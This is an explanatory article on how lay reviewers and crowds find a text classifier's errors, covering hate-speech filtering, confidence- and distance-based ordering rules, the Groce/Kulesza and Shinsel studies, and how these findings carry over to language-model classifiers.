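# How non-expert reviewers find a classifier's errors, and how the variety of inputs and reviewers matters

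## How people check a classifier, and how errors get past them

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters and programs that sort news stories by subject are both classifiers. Developers usually build one by machine learning. They collect examples whose categories they already know (the training data), and an algorithm uses these to derive a rule for labelling new inputs. More recently, developers have also begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as classifiers by describing the categories in a written instruction.

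Both kinds of classifier make mistakes. *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) lists some ordinary causes: noisy or scarce training data, a rule too simple for the concept, and training examples that differ from later inputs. Someone has to check the labels, and the people who do, here called reviewers, often know nothing about machine learning or software testing. Sometimes no expert could replace them. For example, only the owner of a mailbox can say whether a message is in the right folder. In other cases experts exist, but the program produces far more output than they could read.

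### A filter for hateful web pages

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a firm that wants to keep its clients' advertisements off web pages with racist, antisemitic or similar content. The firm's classifier gives each page a "hate score". Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and the firm blocks advertising on every page above 0.5. A page that scores 0.97 then gets the label "hateful" with a confidence of 0.97, and a page that scores 0.02 gets the label "harmless" with a confidence of 0.98. Confidence is the classifier's own estimate of the probability that its label is right. A classifier is well calibrated if these estimates match the facts, so that, for example, nine in ten labels with confidence 0.9 are right.

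To judge whether a label is wrong, researchers compare it with an answer they treat as correct, called the gold label. For hateful content, gold labels have to come from people, often crowd workers hired by the task through online markets such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, needed gold labels for 1,200 German TikTok comments, some of them hostile to immigrants. Three or six crowd workers judged each comment, and the majority's answer became the gold label. The workers agreed with one another only moderately. An expert who labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' answers agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous. Gold labels of this kind are useful but can be wrong, and when a study reports that a reviewer missed an error,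 the error is a label that differs from the gold label.

### Judging outputs and searching for failures

The firm can show its reviewers pages with the classifier's labels and ask whether each label is right. Or it can ask them to find pages that the classifier gets wrong, as Attenberg and colleagues did when they paid crowd workers for pages that the filter misclassified.

A reviewer who judges outputs can catch only the errors on the pages they are given, so much depends on who chose those pages and how. If the firm drew the pages at random, the share of wrong labels among them also gives an estimate of the classifier's overall error rate. A reviewer who searches for errors can try kinds of page that nobody thought to include, but the errors they find can't be used to estimate the overall rate, because they were looking for failures.

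Complaints from users have the same drawback. Davies (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes over social media platforms' decisions, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. People dispute the decisions they believe are wrong, so the share that such a body reverses can be far from the platform's error rate. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that independent experts commissioned by Facebook made this point in 2019, when they wanted the company to publish its rate of reversals on appeal, but not as the only public measure of accuracy.

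### How an error survives

A wrong label can remain after a review because nobody checked it, because a reviewer checked it and accepted it, or because reviewers disagree about whether it is wrong.

When reviewers see only a small part of a classifier's output, most of the errors are usually in the part they don't see, and many of those are never discovered. A bank eventually learns that its classifier let a fraudulent card payment through, because the customer complains. But Attenberg and colleagues point out that a firm usually never finds out when its filter passes a hateful page.

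A false acceptance is a wrong label that a reviewer examined and marked as right. The reviewer may have skimmed the page, failed to recognise a coded insult, or trusted the classifier. A study that relies only on the reviewer's verdict cannot detect these errors. Groce and colleagues, for instance, define a failure as a label that the user marks as incorrect, so an error the user approves does not count as one. This definition is reasonable for a private mailbox, where the user decides which labels are correct.

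Disagreement over definitions is harder to deal with. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four language models the sentences of HateCheck, a published test suite for hate-speech classifiers. All four models contradicted the gold label on 26 sentences. Of these, 24 abused an individual or another target outside the protected groups, as in "You are human garbage", and HateCheck therefore classes them as not hateful. Whether the models were wrong depends on how one defines hate speech. A careful, honest reviewer who counts such abuse as hate speech will approve all 24 of the models' labels. Attenberg and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that nobody would dispute the truth about a page once it was known. In practice, the dispute may stay unresolved. Appeals Centre Europe can "overturn" or "uphold" a platform's decision, but its rulings do not bind the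 platform, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

### Counting what reviewers find

The counts in the following table are invented. The filter has labelled 1,000 pages, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer has checked 200 of the labels.

| | Reviewer marked label wrong | Reviewer marked label right | Nobody reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label wrong (by gold label) | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
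| Label right (by gold label) | 8 | 152 | 740 | 900 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 10 wrong labels that the reviewer approved are false acceptances, and the 8 right labels that they marked as wrong are false alarms. The miss rate is the share of all errors that the reviewer did not report. This reviewer never saw 60 of the 100 errors and falsely accepted another 10, so the miss rate is 70%, even though they recognised three quarters of the errors on the pages they saw.

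Yield is the share of reviewed outputs that are errors, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. Without gold labels, the firm would know only that the reviewer had marked 38 labels as wrong, so it would estimate the yield at 19%. That estimate is close only because the false alarms happen to offset most of the false acceptances.

Coverage is the share of outputs that someone has reviewed or that closely resemble a reviewed one. It is at least 20% in the table, and higher if any of the other 800 pages closely resemble the 200 reviewed. Groce and colleagues give an example with ten outputs, nine of which have the same label and very similar inputs, while the tenth has a different label and an unusual input. Checking one of the nine covers 90% of the outputs, while checking only the tenth covers 10%. One output covers another only if their inputs are similar and their labels match, since a different label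 suggests that the classifier reached it in a different way. Coverage also assumes that such outputs are either all correct or all wrong, but Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, caution that an error on one input does not guarantee an error on another with similar features and similar confidence.

### When hateful pages are rare

Errors were common in the invented table, but the real filter faces a different situation because Attenberg and colleagues estimate that hateful pages make up less than 0.1% of the web. The example below assumes a prevalence (the share of hateful pages among those a reviewer sees) of 0.1% and a classifier that is right 95% of the time on hateful pages and on harmless ones. (Attenberg and colleagues wrote "95% error rate", but their figures only work if they meant 95% accuracy.) A random draw of 20,000 pages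 then gives roughly the following.

| | Filter labels page hateful | Filter labels page harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful page | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless page | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,018 | 18,982 | 20,000 |

The firm cares most about the hateful pages that its filter misses, which average about one in every 20,000 pages. Reviewers would need about 167 hours to read 20,000 pages at half a minute each, and a sample of that size has only about a 63% chance of containing at least one missed hateful page. For a 95% chance, they would need to read about 60,000 pages. The error is still not negligible, since a filter that processes a billion pages would let about 50,000 hateful ones through.

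In the sample, 999 of the 1,000 errors are harmless pages labeled "hateful". If the firm asked its reviewers to check only the 1,018 flagged pages, the labels on 98% of them would be wrong, but the reviewers would find none of the hate speech that the classifier missed.

The assumption of 95% accuracy dates from 2011 but is still reasonable. The four language models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 scored between 95.3% and 96.6% on HateCheck, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences. However, HateCheck's sentences are constructed for testing and differ from ordinary web text.

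Rarity also makes published error rates easy to misread. The 999 wrongly flagged pages are 5% of all pages but 98% of the flagged ones. Meta has published both kinds of figure. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of its actions against content that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so eight or nine actions in a hundred were mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that in an earlier quarter, less than 0.1% of everything users posted was wrongly removed. Neither measure includes harmful posts that stayed up. According to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*, EU law requires platforms to report the "accuracy and rate of error" of their automated moderation, which could mean either kind of figure.

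### Variety of inputs, reviewers and tools

Few firms can afford random review under these conditions, so they choose what reviewers see. A common shortcut is to select inputs that match a list of known hateful words. Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) note that earlier collections of hateful tweets often contained only tweets that matched such a list, which makes hate speech easier to find but may leave out hate speech expressed in other words. A keyword list therefore reduces input diversity, which is how much the reviewed inputs differ from one another and from the training data.

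Variety among reviewers is separate from variety among inputs. A reviewer pool is the group from which a firm or researcher draws reviewers, with its mix of backgrounds, attitudes and skills. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that their six crowd workers were predominantly white and all lived in Germany, and that a more diverse panel might have produced different gold labels on contested topics. But even a diverse pool can't catch errors on pages that none of its reviewers see. And a single reviewer who misjudges a coded insult will misjudge it each time it appears, however varied the pages are.

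Reviewing tools can also differ, even when the pages and reviewers stay the same. A tool sets the wording of the question, the order of the pages, and whether reviewers see the classifier's answer and confidence. The wording alone can matter a good deal. When Hakimi and colleagues asked workers in a first pilot for one overall judgement, agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement in the later rounds was between 0.43 and 0.49 on a comparable scale.

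### Why confident errors are harder to find

Reviewers can also choose pages by the classifier's confidence, starting with the least confident labels. Suppose the classifier is well calibrated and has given 1,000 labels with confidence 0.55 and 100,000 with confidence 0.99. About 450 of the less confident labels are wrong, so a reviewer who checks 100 of them should encounter about 45 errors, compared with one in 100 of the more confident labels. But the more confident group contains about 1,000 errors in total, more than twice as many as the less confident group.

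A confident error, also called a "surprise failure" or "unknown unknown", is a wrong output given with high confidence. Groce and colleagues note that reviewers who check the least confident labels first will miss such errors "almost by definition". *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) argues that the places worth finding are those where errors are more frequent than the stated confidence implies, since even a well-calibrated classifier is wrong on one in ten of the labels it gives with confidence 0.9.

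Such places exist because many classifiers are overconfident. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found this in nine language-model classifiers that screen chatbot conversations. Later results vary by model. Wang and Song (2026) found that confidence separated right labels from wrong ones well for two of the models they tested, but another model had a confidence of 0.9 or more in 84% of its errors. The source of the training labels also seems to matter. Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on labels from people and on labels from two language models. Errors with confidence above 0.90 made up 2–14% of all errors with human labels, compared with 11–30% or 21–39% with machine labels, depending on which language model supplied them. A firm that sends only low-confidence outputs to its reviewers would therefore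 catch a smaller share of the errors if its classifier was trained on machine labels.

Lakkaraju and colleagues give an example of how confident errors can arise. A classifier learns to tell dogs from cats, but all the dogs in its training data are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the classifier may rely on colour alone and label a white dog a cat with high confidence. The hate-speech filter can go wrong in the same way on a form of hatred its builders never considered. Attenberg and colleagues mention two real cases, hatred of dwarves and hatred of data miners. Such errors tend to cluster, since the classifier could mislabel any white dog, so a reviewer who has found one has a good idea of where to look for more.

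## How the choice of outputs changes what lay testers find

Lay reviewers check only a few outputs. Groce and colleagues cite spreadsheet research suggesting that people will judge perhaps fewer than ten test cases, and they doubt that even scientists would think it worthwhile to check more than a few tens. With so few checks, the order of the outputs matters a lot. Groce and colleagues compared several orders, first in simulations and then with people. They considered only ordering methods that work with most kinds of classifier and run fast enough for applications such as an email program.

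### Three ways to order the messages

Under the low-confidence rule, reviewers start with the inputs that the classifier labeled with the least confidence. These inputs usually lie near the boundary between two categories, where errors are common.

Under the distance rule, reviewers start with the messages that differ most from the training data. Groce and colleagues measure the difference by cosine distance. To calculate it, one turns each message into a list of numbers that records how often each word occurs in it. The cosine similarity of two messages, a and b, is then

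(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

where a₁ is the count of the first word in message a, and the length of a message is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The similarity is 1 if both messages use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no word in common. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, and a message's score is its average distance from all the training messages.

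The missing-words rule uses the 20 words most informative about a message's category. Groce and colleagues find them by information gain, which is how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the category. Reviewers start with the messages that contain the fewest of these words, because the classifier has little evidence for its labels on those messages.

Suppose a classifier sorts messages into Cars, Motorcycles, Computers and Religion, and its developer trained it on only four messages: "engine dealer thanks" (Cars), "engine helmet thanks" (Motorcycles), "windows disk thanks" (Computers) and "church prayer thanks" (Religion). The word "thanks" occurs in all four, so only the other seven words are informative about the category. The table shows four new messages. Its confidence values are invented, but the distances are calculated from the formula.

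| Message | Classifier's label | Correct label | Confidence | Average distance | Informative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "engine dealer helmet" | Cars | Motorcycles | 0.45 | 0.67 | 3 |
| B: "windows disk thanks" | Computers | Computers | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2 |
| C: "tint rear windows scratched" | Computers | Cars | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1 |
| D: "anyone info group thanks" | Computers | Religion | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0 |

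Message C, for example, shares one word with the Computers training message and none with the other three. Its similarity to the Computers message is 1 / (√4 × √3), or 0.29, so its average similarity across the four messages is 0.07 and its average distance is 0.93.

The low-confidence rule orders the messages A, D, C, B. The distance rule orders them C, D, A, B, and the missing-words rule orders them D, C, B, A. A reviewer with time for only one message would find a different error under each rule. Message A is ambiguous, C contains a familiar word in an unfamiliar setting, and D has almost no clue to its topic.

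### Letting one judgement cover similar messages

Reviewers can also save time if one judgement counts for several messages. *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that does this. When a tester marks a label as right or wrong, the tool puts the same mark, in grey, on every unjudged message that has the same label and a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the judged one. A bar shows the tester's coverage, which is the share of messages marked by either the tester or the tool.

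The team chose a low similarity threshold, 0.05, in pilot tests. In the invented example, message B has a similarity of 0.29 to both C and D, and the classifier has labelled all three "Computers". A tester who correctly approves B would cause the tool to wrongly approve C and D too. If the tester instead rejects C, the tool would wrongly reject B. A single shared word affects similarity less in longer messages, but the real tool still made both kinds of mistake.

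### What simulated reviewers found

For the simulations, Groce and colleagues used three collections of text that already had gold labels:

- 11,293 messages from 20 internet newsgroups
- 5,485 Reuters news stories on eight subjects
- 3,672 emails from one Enron user's account, in 25 folders of very unequal size

They trained classifiers on 100 to 2,000 texts from each collection with two common learning algorithms, Naive Bayes and the support vector machine. Each rule then selected 5 to 25 of the remaining texts. They used the gold labels in place of a reviewer, so the simulated reviewer recognised every error among the selected texts, which a person might not.

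All three rules had a higher yield than random selection in all six combinations of collection and algorithm. The low-confidence rule did best in five, and the distance rule did best on the Enron emails with Naive Bayes. The missing-words rule improved least on random selection.

A support vector machine trained on 2,000 Reuters stories misclassified only 3.5% of the other 3,485, or about 120 stories, but 63% of the tests chosen by the low-confidence rule found an error. At these rates, a reviewer who checked 25 stories chosen by the rule would find about 16 errors, compared with about one in a random selection. The reviewer would still miss about 87% of the classifier's errors, because 25 checks are too few to find most of them.

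Groce and colleagues also simulated what people might do without guidance. One method selected the most typical examples of each category, and another selected the texts with the most informative words. Neither usually did better than random selection, and sometimes they did significantly worse, because even a poor classifier tends to get typical examples right. A firm that tests its hate-speech filter on blatant slurs could overestimate how well it works for the same reason.

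### Confident errors need a different rule

The ranking changed when Groce and colleagues counted only errors above a confidence threshold. They varied the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 because any single cutoff would have been arbitrary. The low-confidence rule was completely ineffective in this range, while random selection finds confident errors about as often as they occur.

The distance rule usually did better than random selection. In three of the six combinations, its advantage was statistically significant at every threshold. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the classifier to have low confidence on unusual messages, giving the distance rule the same weakness as the low-confidence rule. But a message can be unusual without being ambiguous to the classifier, as message C in the table shows.

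The distance rule did poorly on the newsgroup messages with Naive Bayes. Groce and colleagues suggest that the newsgroups overlapped so much that ambiguity caused most errors, while messages far from the training data often lay well inside the correct category. The missing-words rule did significantly better than random selection at some thresholds there, and also on the Enron emails with Naive Bayes. So neither rule reliably finds confident errors in every collection.

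### Whether the rules keep finding the same fault

A high yield could be misleading if the 16 errors in the Reuters example were the same error repeated, because the reviewer would have learned little after the first.

Groce and colleagues checked this in two steps. First, to test whether similar errors tend to have a common cause, they added misclassified texts to the training data with the correct labels and retrained the classifier. Texts similar to the added ones were about twice as likely as randomly chosen texts to change from a wrong label to a right one, which made it reasonable to treat similar errors as one fault. The researchers then repeated the experiments but kept only the highest-ranked text from each group of similar texts, so the selections came from further down each rule's list. For the low-confidence and distance rules, the yield fell moderately at most and sometimes rose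 slightly.

This is good evidence that the rules weren't just finding near-duplicates, but weaker evidence that the errors had different causes, because the check measures similarity by shared words. For example, a classifier that can't recognise sarcasm may fail on two messages with no words in common, and the check would count these as separate faults.

### Ten minutes with 200 messages

Simulated reviewers never get tired or misread a message, so the team also tested people. They recruited 48 participants through a university-wide request. Forty were students, and none had taken more than an introductory course in computer science. The participants checked a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into cars, motorcycles, computers and religion. It had been trained on only 120 messages and was 85% accurate, so it misclassified about 30 messages in each set of 200.

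Every participant worked for ten minutes with each of four versions of the tool, using a different set of messages each time. Three versions each used one of the rules and highlighted the messages it ranked highly, though testers could choose any message. These versions also showed a small picture to explain the ranking: a pie chart of the classifier's probabilities, a fishbowl that was fuller for more unusual messages, or a count of the informative words. The fourth version had no highlighting or pictures.

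| Average per session | Low confidence | Distance | Missing words | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 30 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| Miss rate | 59% | 66% | 67% | 78% |
| Rating of the tool's helpfulness, out of 7 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Rating of own success, out of 21 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

Testers found significantly more errors with each rule than without help, and nearly twice as many with the low-confidence rule. They rated their own success highest with the missing-words rule, even though they found fewer errors with it than with either of the other two.

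The unaided version lacked both the highlighting and the grey marks, so some of the improvement over unaided testing may come from the marks, which showed testers which messages they could skip. This doesn't affect the comparison among the three rules, because all three versions had the marks. But the reported significance tests compare each rule only with unaided testing, so the differences among the rules are less certain.

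The rules also helped people much less than they helped the simulated reviewers. Averaged over the three versions, testers made about 55 judgements in a session and found about 11 errors, compared with about eight expected in a random selection of 55 messages. This is partly because 55 is more than a quarter of the set, so testers soon ran out of the most promising messages. They were also free to ignore the highlighting, and most began by checking the tool's grey marks. Groce and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between methods were considerably smaller with people, although the low-confidence rule again did best.

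The setting limits the results in other ways. The messages dated from 1994 and mentioned people and products that younger participants may not have known. The participants also had no personal stake in the classifier, and might have worked harder if they had been testing the filter on their own mailboxes.

### The Mission Aviation Fellowship message

One person in a newsgroup on Christianity asked whether anyone knew about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship and what it did. The classifier in the study labelled the message "Computers" with high confidence. This error was among the five that participants found least often.

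The message contained none of the 20 informative words, so the missing-words rule gave it the highest possible priority, 1.00. The distance rule gave it 0.58 because it was fairly similar to other messages about computers, and the low-confidence rule gave it only 0.14. Among testers who had this message in their set, 19 of 23 found the error with the missing-words rule, 11 of 25 with the distance rule and 9 of 24 with the low-confidence rule.

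The rule with the lowest total thus did best on one of the hardest errors. But the researchers singled out this message because it was hard to find, and one message can't show that the missing-words rule is better for confident errors in general. The sets contained too few such errors for a statistical test. Still, the other four of the five hardest errors were also very short messages, which suggests that the difficulty wasn't peculiar to this one. Groce and colleagues proposed combining the rules, for instance by taking a weighted average of their priorities.

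### Why approvals spread better than rejections

With the grey marks, 55 judgements covered an average of 117 of the 200 messages, and two participants reached all 200. The same judgements covered 623 messages when the team later applied them to a set of 1,448. A message counted as covered if it received a mark, even an incorrect one.

In the sessions, the tool's approvals agreed with the gold label 92% of the time, as often as the testers' own approvals. Its rejections agreed only 19% of the time. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that testers could safely skip the messages the tool had approved.

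That conclusion looks too favorable, because 85% of the labels were already right. A tool that approved messages at random would have been correct about 85% of the time, and one that rejected them at random about 15%. The approvals were therefore moderately better than chance, and the rejections were hardly better. One wrong label is weak evidence that the labels of loosely similar messages are also wrong, especially with a threshold as low as 0.05.

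The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. The tool rejected about seven messages per session, most of them false alarms, which gave the tester five or six extra messages to check. It approved about 55, including about four false acceptances. Testers who skip the approved messages will not see those four errors, and the coverage bar will show them as tested.

The testers' own rejections were more reliable. "Wrong" marks agreed with the gold label 77% of the time, and "maybe wrong" marks 43%. In pilot interviews, some people said they used "maybe wrong" as a reminder to come back later, but the tool spread these marks to similar messages as if they were tentative rejections. This can't fully explain the tool's poor accuracy, because the rejections it derived from "wrong" marks were just as unreliable.

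The tool also used the testers' approvals as new training data, which raised the classifier's accuracy by an average of three percentage points. However, finding errors and improving a classifier are separate goals, and a selection rule that helps with one may not help with the other. Hakimi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing comments to train a hate speech classifier. Choosing low-confidence or varied comments was not reliably better than choosing at random. They caution that a language model had already filtered the comments for relevance, which may have left less for the selection rules to improve.

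### Which findings carry over to language models

Groce and colleagues' classifiers worked mainly from the words in a message. Later classifiers use neural networks, which also take account of word order and context, so the earlier results may not hold for them.

The low-confidence rule has worked well for one kind of neural classifier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, tested it on BERT, an older language model that developers adapt to a task with labelled examples. One version sorted 7,600 news items into four categories with 93% accuracy. When the least confident labels came first, the wrong labels were on average about 15% of the way down the list, compared with 50% in a random order. Several methods based on distance from the training data did much worse, at 39% to 50%, though their ranking procedure was more complicated than Groce and colleagues'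 distance rule.

Li and colleagues also combined the two ideas, much as Groce and colleagues had proposed. Their score gives a weight of 0.8 to how close the runner-up category comes to the predicted one, and 0.2 to how few training examples of the predicted category lie nearby. On the news items, this moved the average error only from 15% to 14% of the way down the list. On 70,000 encyclopedia entries, it moved from 9% to 4%. These tests again used gold labels instead of reviewers, so the gain for people may be smaller.

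A chatbot-style model that classifies from a written instruction is a harder case. It can write out a probability that its answer is right, and *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses these probabilities to help decide which labels a person should check. Its tasks include classifying the political leaning of news articles and attitudes to climate change. The method's guarantees about error hold even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated, which is useful because they can be badly wrong. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a model gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 78% of the items in an empathy task. Only 38% of those labels were right, compared with 37% for the task as a whole, so nearly half of all its labels were wrong despite high confidence. On most of the other tasks, confidence still helped to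 rank labels by how likely they were to be right.

The distance rule may not work at all for a model that works from an instruction, because there may be no training examples for the task to measure distance from. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) instead measures distance from the inputs already tested and picks the remaining input farthest from them. In experiments with 46 prompt templates (instructions with blanks for the input), this uncovered more failures within a limited budget. The best distance measure used file compression, counting two texts as similar if they compress much better together than separately.

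Seeking variety can reduce the number of failures found, though. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports tests of five systems in which a search that rewarded varied inputs found more types of failure on every system, but fewer failures in total than the same kind of search without that reward. Groce and colleagues' testers faced a similar choice. They found the most errors with the low-confidence rule, but the missing-words rule was better for the Mission Aviation Fellowship message.

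Similarity-based coverage, which treats approval of one output as evidence about similar inputs, is probably the 2014 idea that transfers least safely to language models. These models often choose their words partly at random, so the same input can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with five answers to each prompt and then tries to predict which prompts will fail only after many more. One approved answer doesn't show that the model will always handle that input correctly, and it is even weaker evidence about a similar input. Developers can reduce the problem by turning the randomness down, as Hakimi and colleagues did when their models labelled comments.

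A search for confident errors can also turn up mistakes in the gold labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) examined a language model's results on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The model gave the gold label a probability below 0.7% in 45 cases, and inspection showed that 75% of those labels were wrong. Among the 136 cases with a probability below 5%, 67% of the labels were wrong. A reviewer who approved the model's answer in such a case would often have been right, but a study that relied on the gold labels would have recorded a false acceptance.

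## What larger groups of testers find and what they wrongly approve

Even with the best of the three ordering rules, people who tested alone for ten minutes missed 59% of the classifier's errors. In *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants*, Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues (2011) measured how much adding testers helps. They had in mind small groups that share a classifier, such as colleagues with a common spam filter or tenants with one security system. Members check the classifier when it suits them and may never meet, so each new tester starts from a screen that already shows earlier testers' decisions.

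### How the researchers built the crowds

The participants were 48 university students with little or no programming experience. Each tested the classifier for ten minutes in each of four conditions, either alone or with the judgements of one, six or eleven earlier testers on the screen. They used a different set of 194 to 199 newsgroup messages each time, and the researchers balanced the order of the conditions and which message set went with each. The classifier sorted messages into the same four topics as in the earlier study. It was 85–88% accurate, which left about 28 errors in each set. The tool again marked low-confidence messages as the ones to test first, but it listed messages by date unless the participant chose another order.

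The stored judgements came from 12 people who had tested alone in the study by Kulesza and colleagues, with the same time limit and tool features. Shinsel and colleagues left out one man who performed almost three times as well as anyone else, because his judgements would have left the new participants with little to do. The other 11 formed the largest crowd. The median performer served as the single partner, and every second person in the ranking went into the crowd of six, so both larger crowds mixed strong and weak testers.

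Leaving him out made the crowd sizes easier to compare but removed evidence of how much testers differ. The partner found 9.8 errors on average. If "performance" means errors found, the excluded man may have found nearly all 28, more than the eleven others found together.

A check mark on the screen meant that earlier testers had approved a label, and an X meant that they had rejected it. If they disagreed, both marks appeared, with the more common one larger. A participant's own judgement replaced the earlier testers', and the tool's grey marks appeared only on messages that nobody had judged. The stored judgements did not change during the session.

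### Each additional tester finds less

The table shows averages per message set. The last row is calculated from ten minutes of work per person, including the stored testers.

| | Alone | With 1 stored tester | With 6 | With 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found in total | 12.7 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Errors left over | 15.8 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Errors found by the stored testers | – | 9.8 | 19.6 | 22.5 |
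| Errors found by the participant | 11.1 | 10.3 | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| Errors found per minute of testing | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The miss rate fell from 55% for participants working alone to 38% with one partner, 20% with a crowd of six and 15% with a crowd of eleven. Nearly all of this improvement came from the crowds. Participants found between 10 and 12 errors in every condition, but somebody in the larger crowds had usually found the same errors already. A participant and the tool's grey marks together added 7.2 errors to those the partner had found, 2.2 to those the six had found and 1.6 to those the eleven had found.

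Errors found per minute fell so steeply partly because each set contained only about 28 errors, so large crowds soon had few left to find. The rate also fell because testers often found the same errors. The eleven stored testers together found only 22.5 different errors, though their individual counts would add up to more than 100 if each found about as many as the median tester. Shinsel and colleagues suggest that this overlap arose because the testers worked at different times, without seeing what others had done. The tool may have added to it by recommending the same messages to everyone.

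### Why six testers approved more errors than eleven

More testers also meant more chances to approve a wrong label. Shinsel and colleagues compared the stored testers' verdicts with the gold labels, using the majority verdict where testers disagreed.

| Stored testers | 1 | 6 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages covered | 26% | 72% | 80% |
| False acceptances | 3.1 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Agreement with the gold label | 88% | 91% | 94% |

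The crowd of six had the most false acceptances. Shinsel and colleagues explain this by how much the testers' work overlapped. Six people cover far more messages than one, so they see more of the classifier's errors and have more chances to approve them. But few of them judge the same message, so a wrong approval is less likely to be corrected. Eleven people cover only slightly more messages than six, so most of the additional judgements go to messages that somebody has already judged, where they can outvote a wrong approval.

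A rough calculation supports this account. The partner's 26% is about 51 messages, roughly what one person judges in ten minutes. If all the stored testers worked at that speed, the six made about 300 judgements on 142 messages, or about two per message, and the eleven made about 560 on 158 messages, or between three and four per message. Two testers who disagree are tied, but three or four can often produce a majority.

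However, outvoting seems to have helped less than the explanation implies. The partner judged about 13 errors and approved 3.1 of them, or 24%. The six approved 30% of all the errors in a set and the eleven approved 24%, and both figures would be higher if they covered only the errors the crowds had judged. Most of the increase from 3.1 to 8.2 approved errors therefore comes from reaching about twice as many errors. Even with several judgements on most messages, the eleven approved at least as large a share of the errors they saw as one person did. Perhaps the errors that only a large crowd reaches are harder to recognise, which would make the comparison slightly unfair to the crowd.

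Agreement with the gold label rose from 88% to 94% mostly because the larger crowds were much better at confirming correct labels. False alarms stayed at three or four per set for every crowd size, even though the larger crowds judged about three times as many messages as the partner, most of them correctly labelled. Agreement is also a weak measure of error finding, since a tester who approved every label would have scored 85–88%.

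Two details make the difference between six and eleven testers less certain. First, the errors that the eleven found and those they wrongly approved add up to 29.4, although a set contained only about 28. Some errors seem to count as both, presumably because one tester marked them wrong while most of the others marked them right. A participant would then have seen a small X beside a larger check mark, so it is generous to count these errors as found.

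Second, the crowds' judgements were fixed, so everyone who worked on a given message set with six stored testers saw the same false acceptances. The average of 8.2 therefore rests on only four sets of stored judgements. Shinsel and colleagues report that the difference between 8.2 and 6.9 is statistically significant (p = 0.034), but their test appears to treat each participant's session as a separate observation. With different testers, the order of six and eleven could change, but the increase from one tester to six is large enough that it would probably remain.

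### Confident errors and sorting by priority

Larger crowds also found more confident errors, which Shinsel and colleagues defined as wrong labels with a confidence of at least 80%. Each set contained only a few such errors. The tool's low-confidence rule directed testers away from them, but testers could ignore it. Eleven people who together cover 80% of a set have to go well beyond the least confident labels, so the crowd may have found more confident errors because it looked at more messages.

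Participants could also find more errors by sorting the list so that the least confident labels came first. Among those who used this order, Shinsel and colleagues compared people above and below the median time of 4 minutes and 55 seconds. Those who used it longer found about as many errors alone as the others did with a partner, and about as many with one partner as the others did with six stored testers.

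Sorting the list lets a tester spend their ten minutes on messages that are more likely to be mislabelled. An additional tester working through the list by date would find some of the same errors, but would take another ten minutes. Once six people have tested the set, they have already found most of the low-confidence errors, so sorting adds little.

Heavy users of the sorted list had lower coverage when they worked alone, because the messages at the top tended to be unusual and the tool spread fewer grey marks from them. This difference almost disappeared with a large crowd. Shinsel and colleagues suggest that a crowd is likely to include both people who look for errors and people who work through the ordinary messages.

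Participants chose whether to sort, which weakens the comparison. Those who sorted may have been more attentive or quicker to learn the tool, and might have found more errors anyway. Still, Kulesza and colleagues found that the low-confidence rule helped when the researchers assigned it, so at least part of the advantage is probably real. Sorting also adds no work, whereas five more testers add 50 minutes of it.

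### Participants kept checking the crowd's work

Shinsel and colleagues found no sign of social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. Participants found about as many errors when they could see eleven other testers' stored check marks as they did alone.

Participants also judged messages that the crowd had already judged. These made up 49% of their judgements with one stored tester, 79% with six and 87% with eleven. Participants disagreed with the crowd on 2.3, 3.9 and 4.4 messages per session, respectively. Shinsel and colleagues conclude that people were verifying the crowd's judgements, and that a larger crowd takes more effort to verify.

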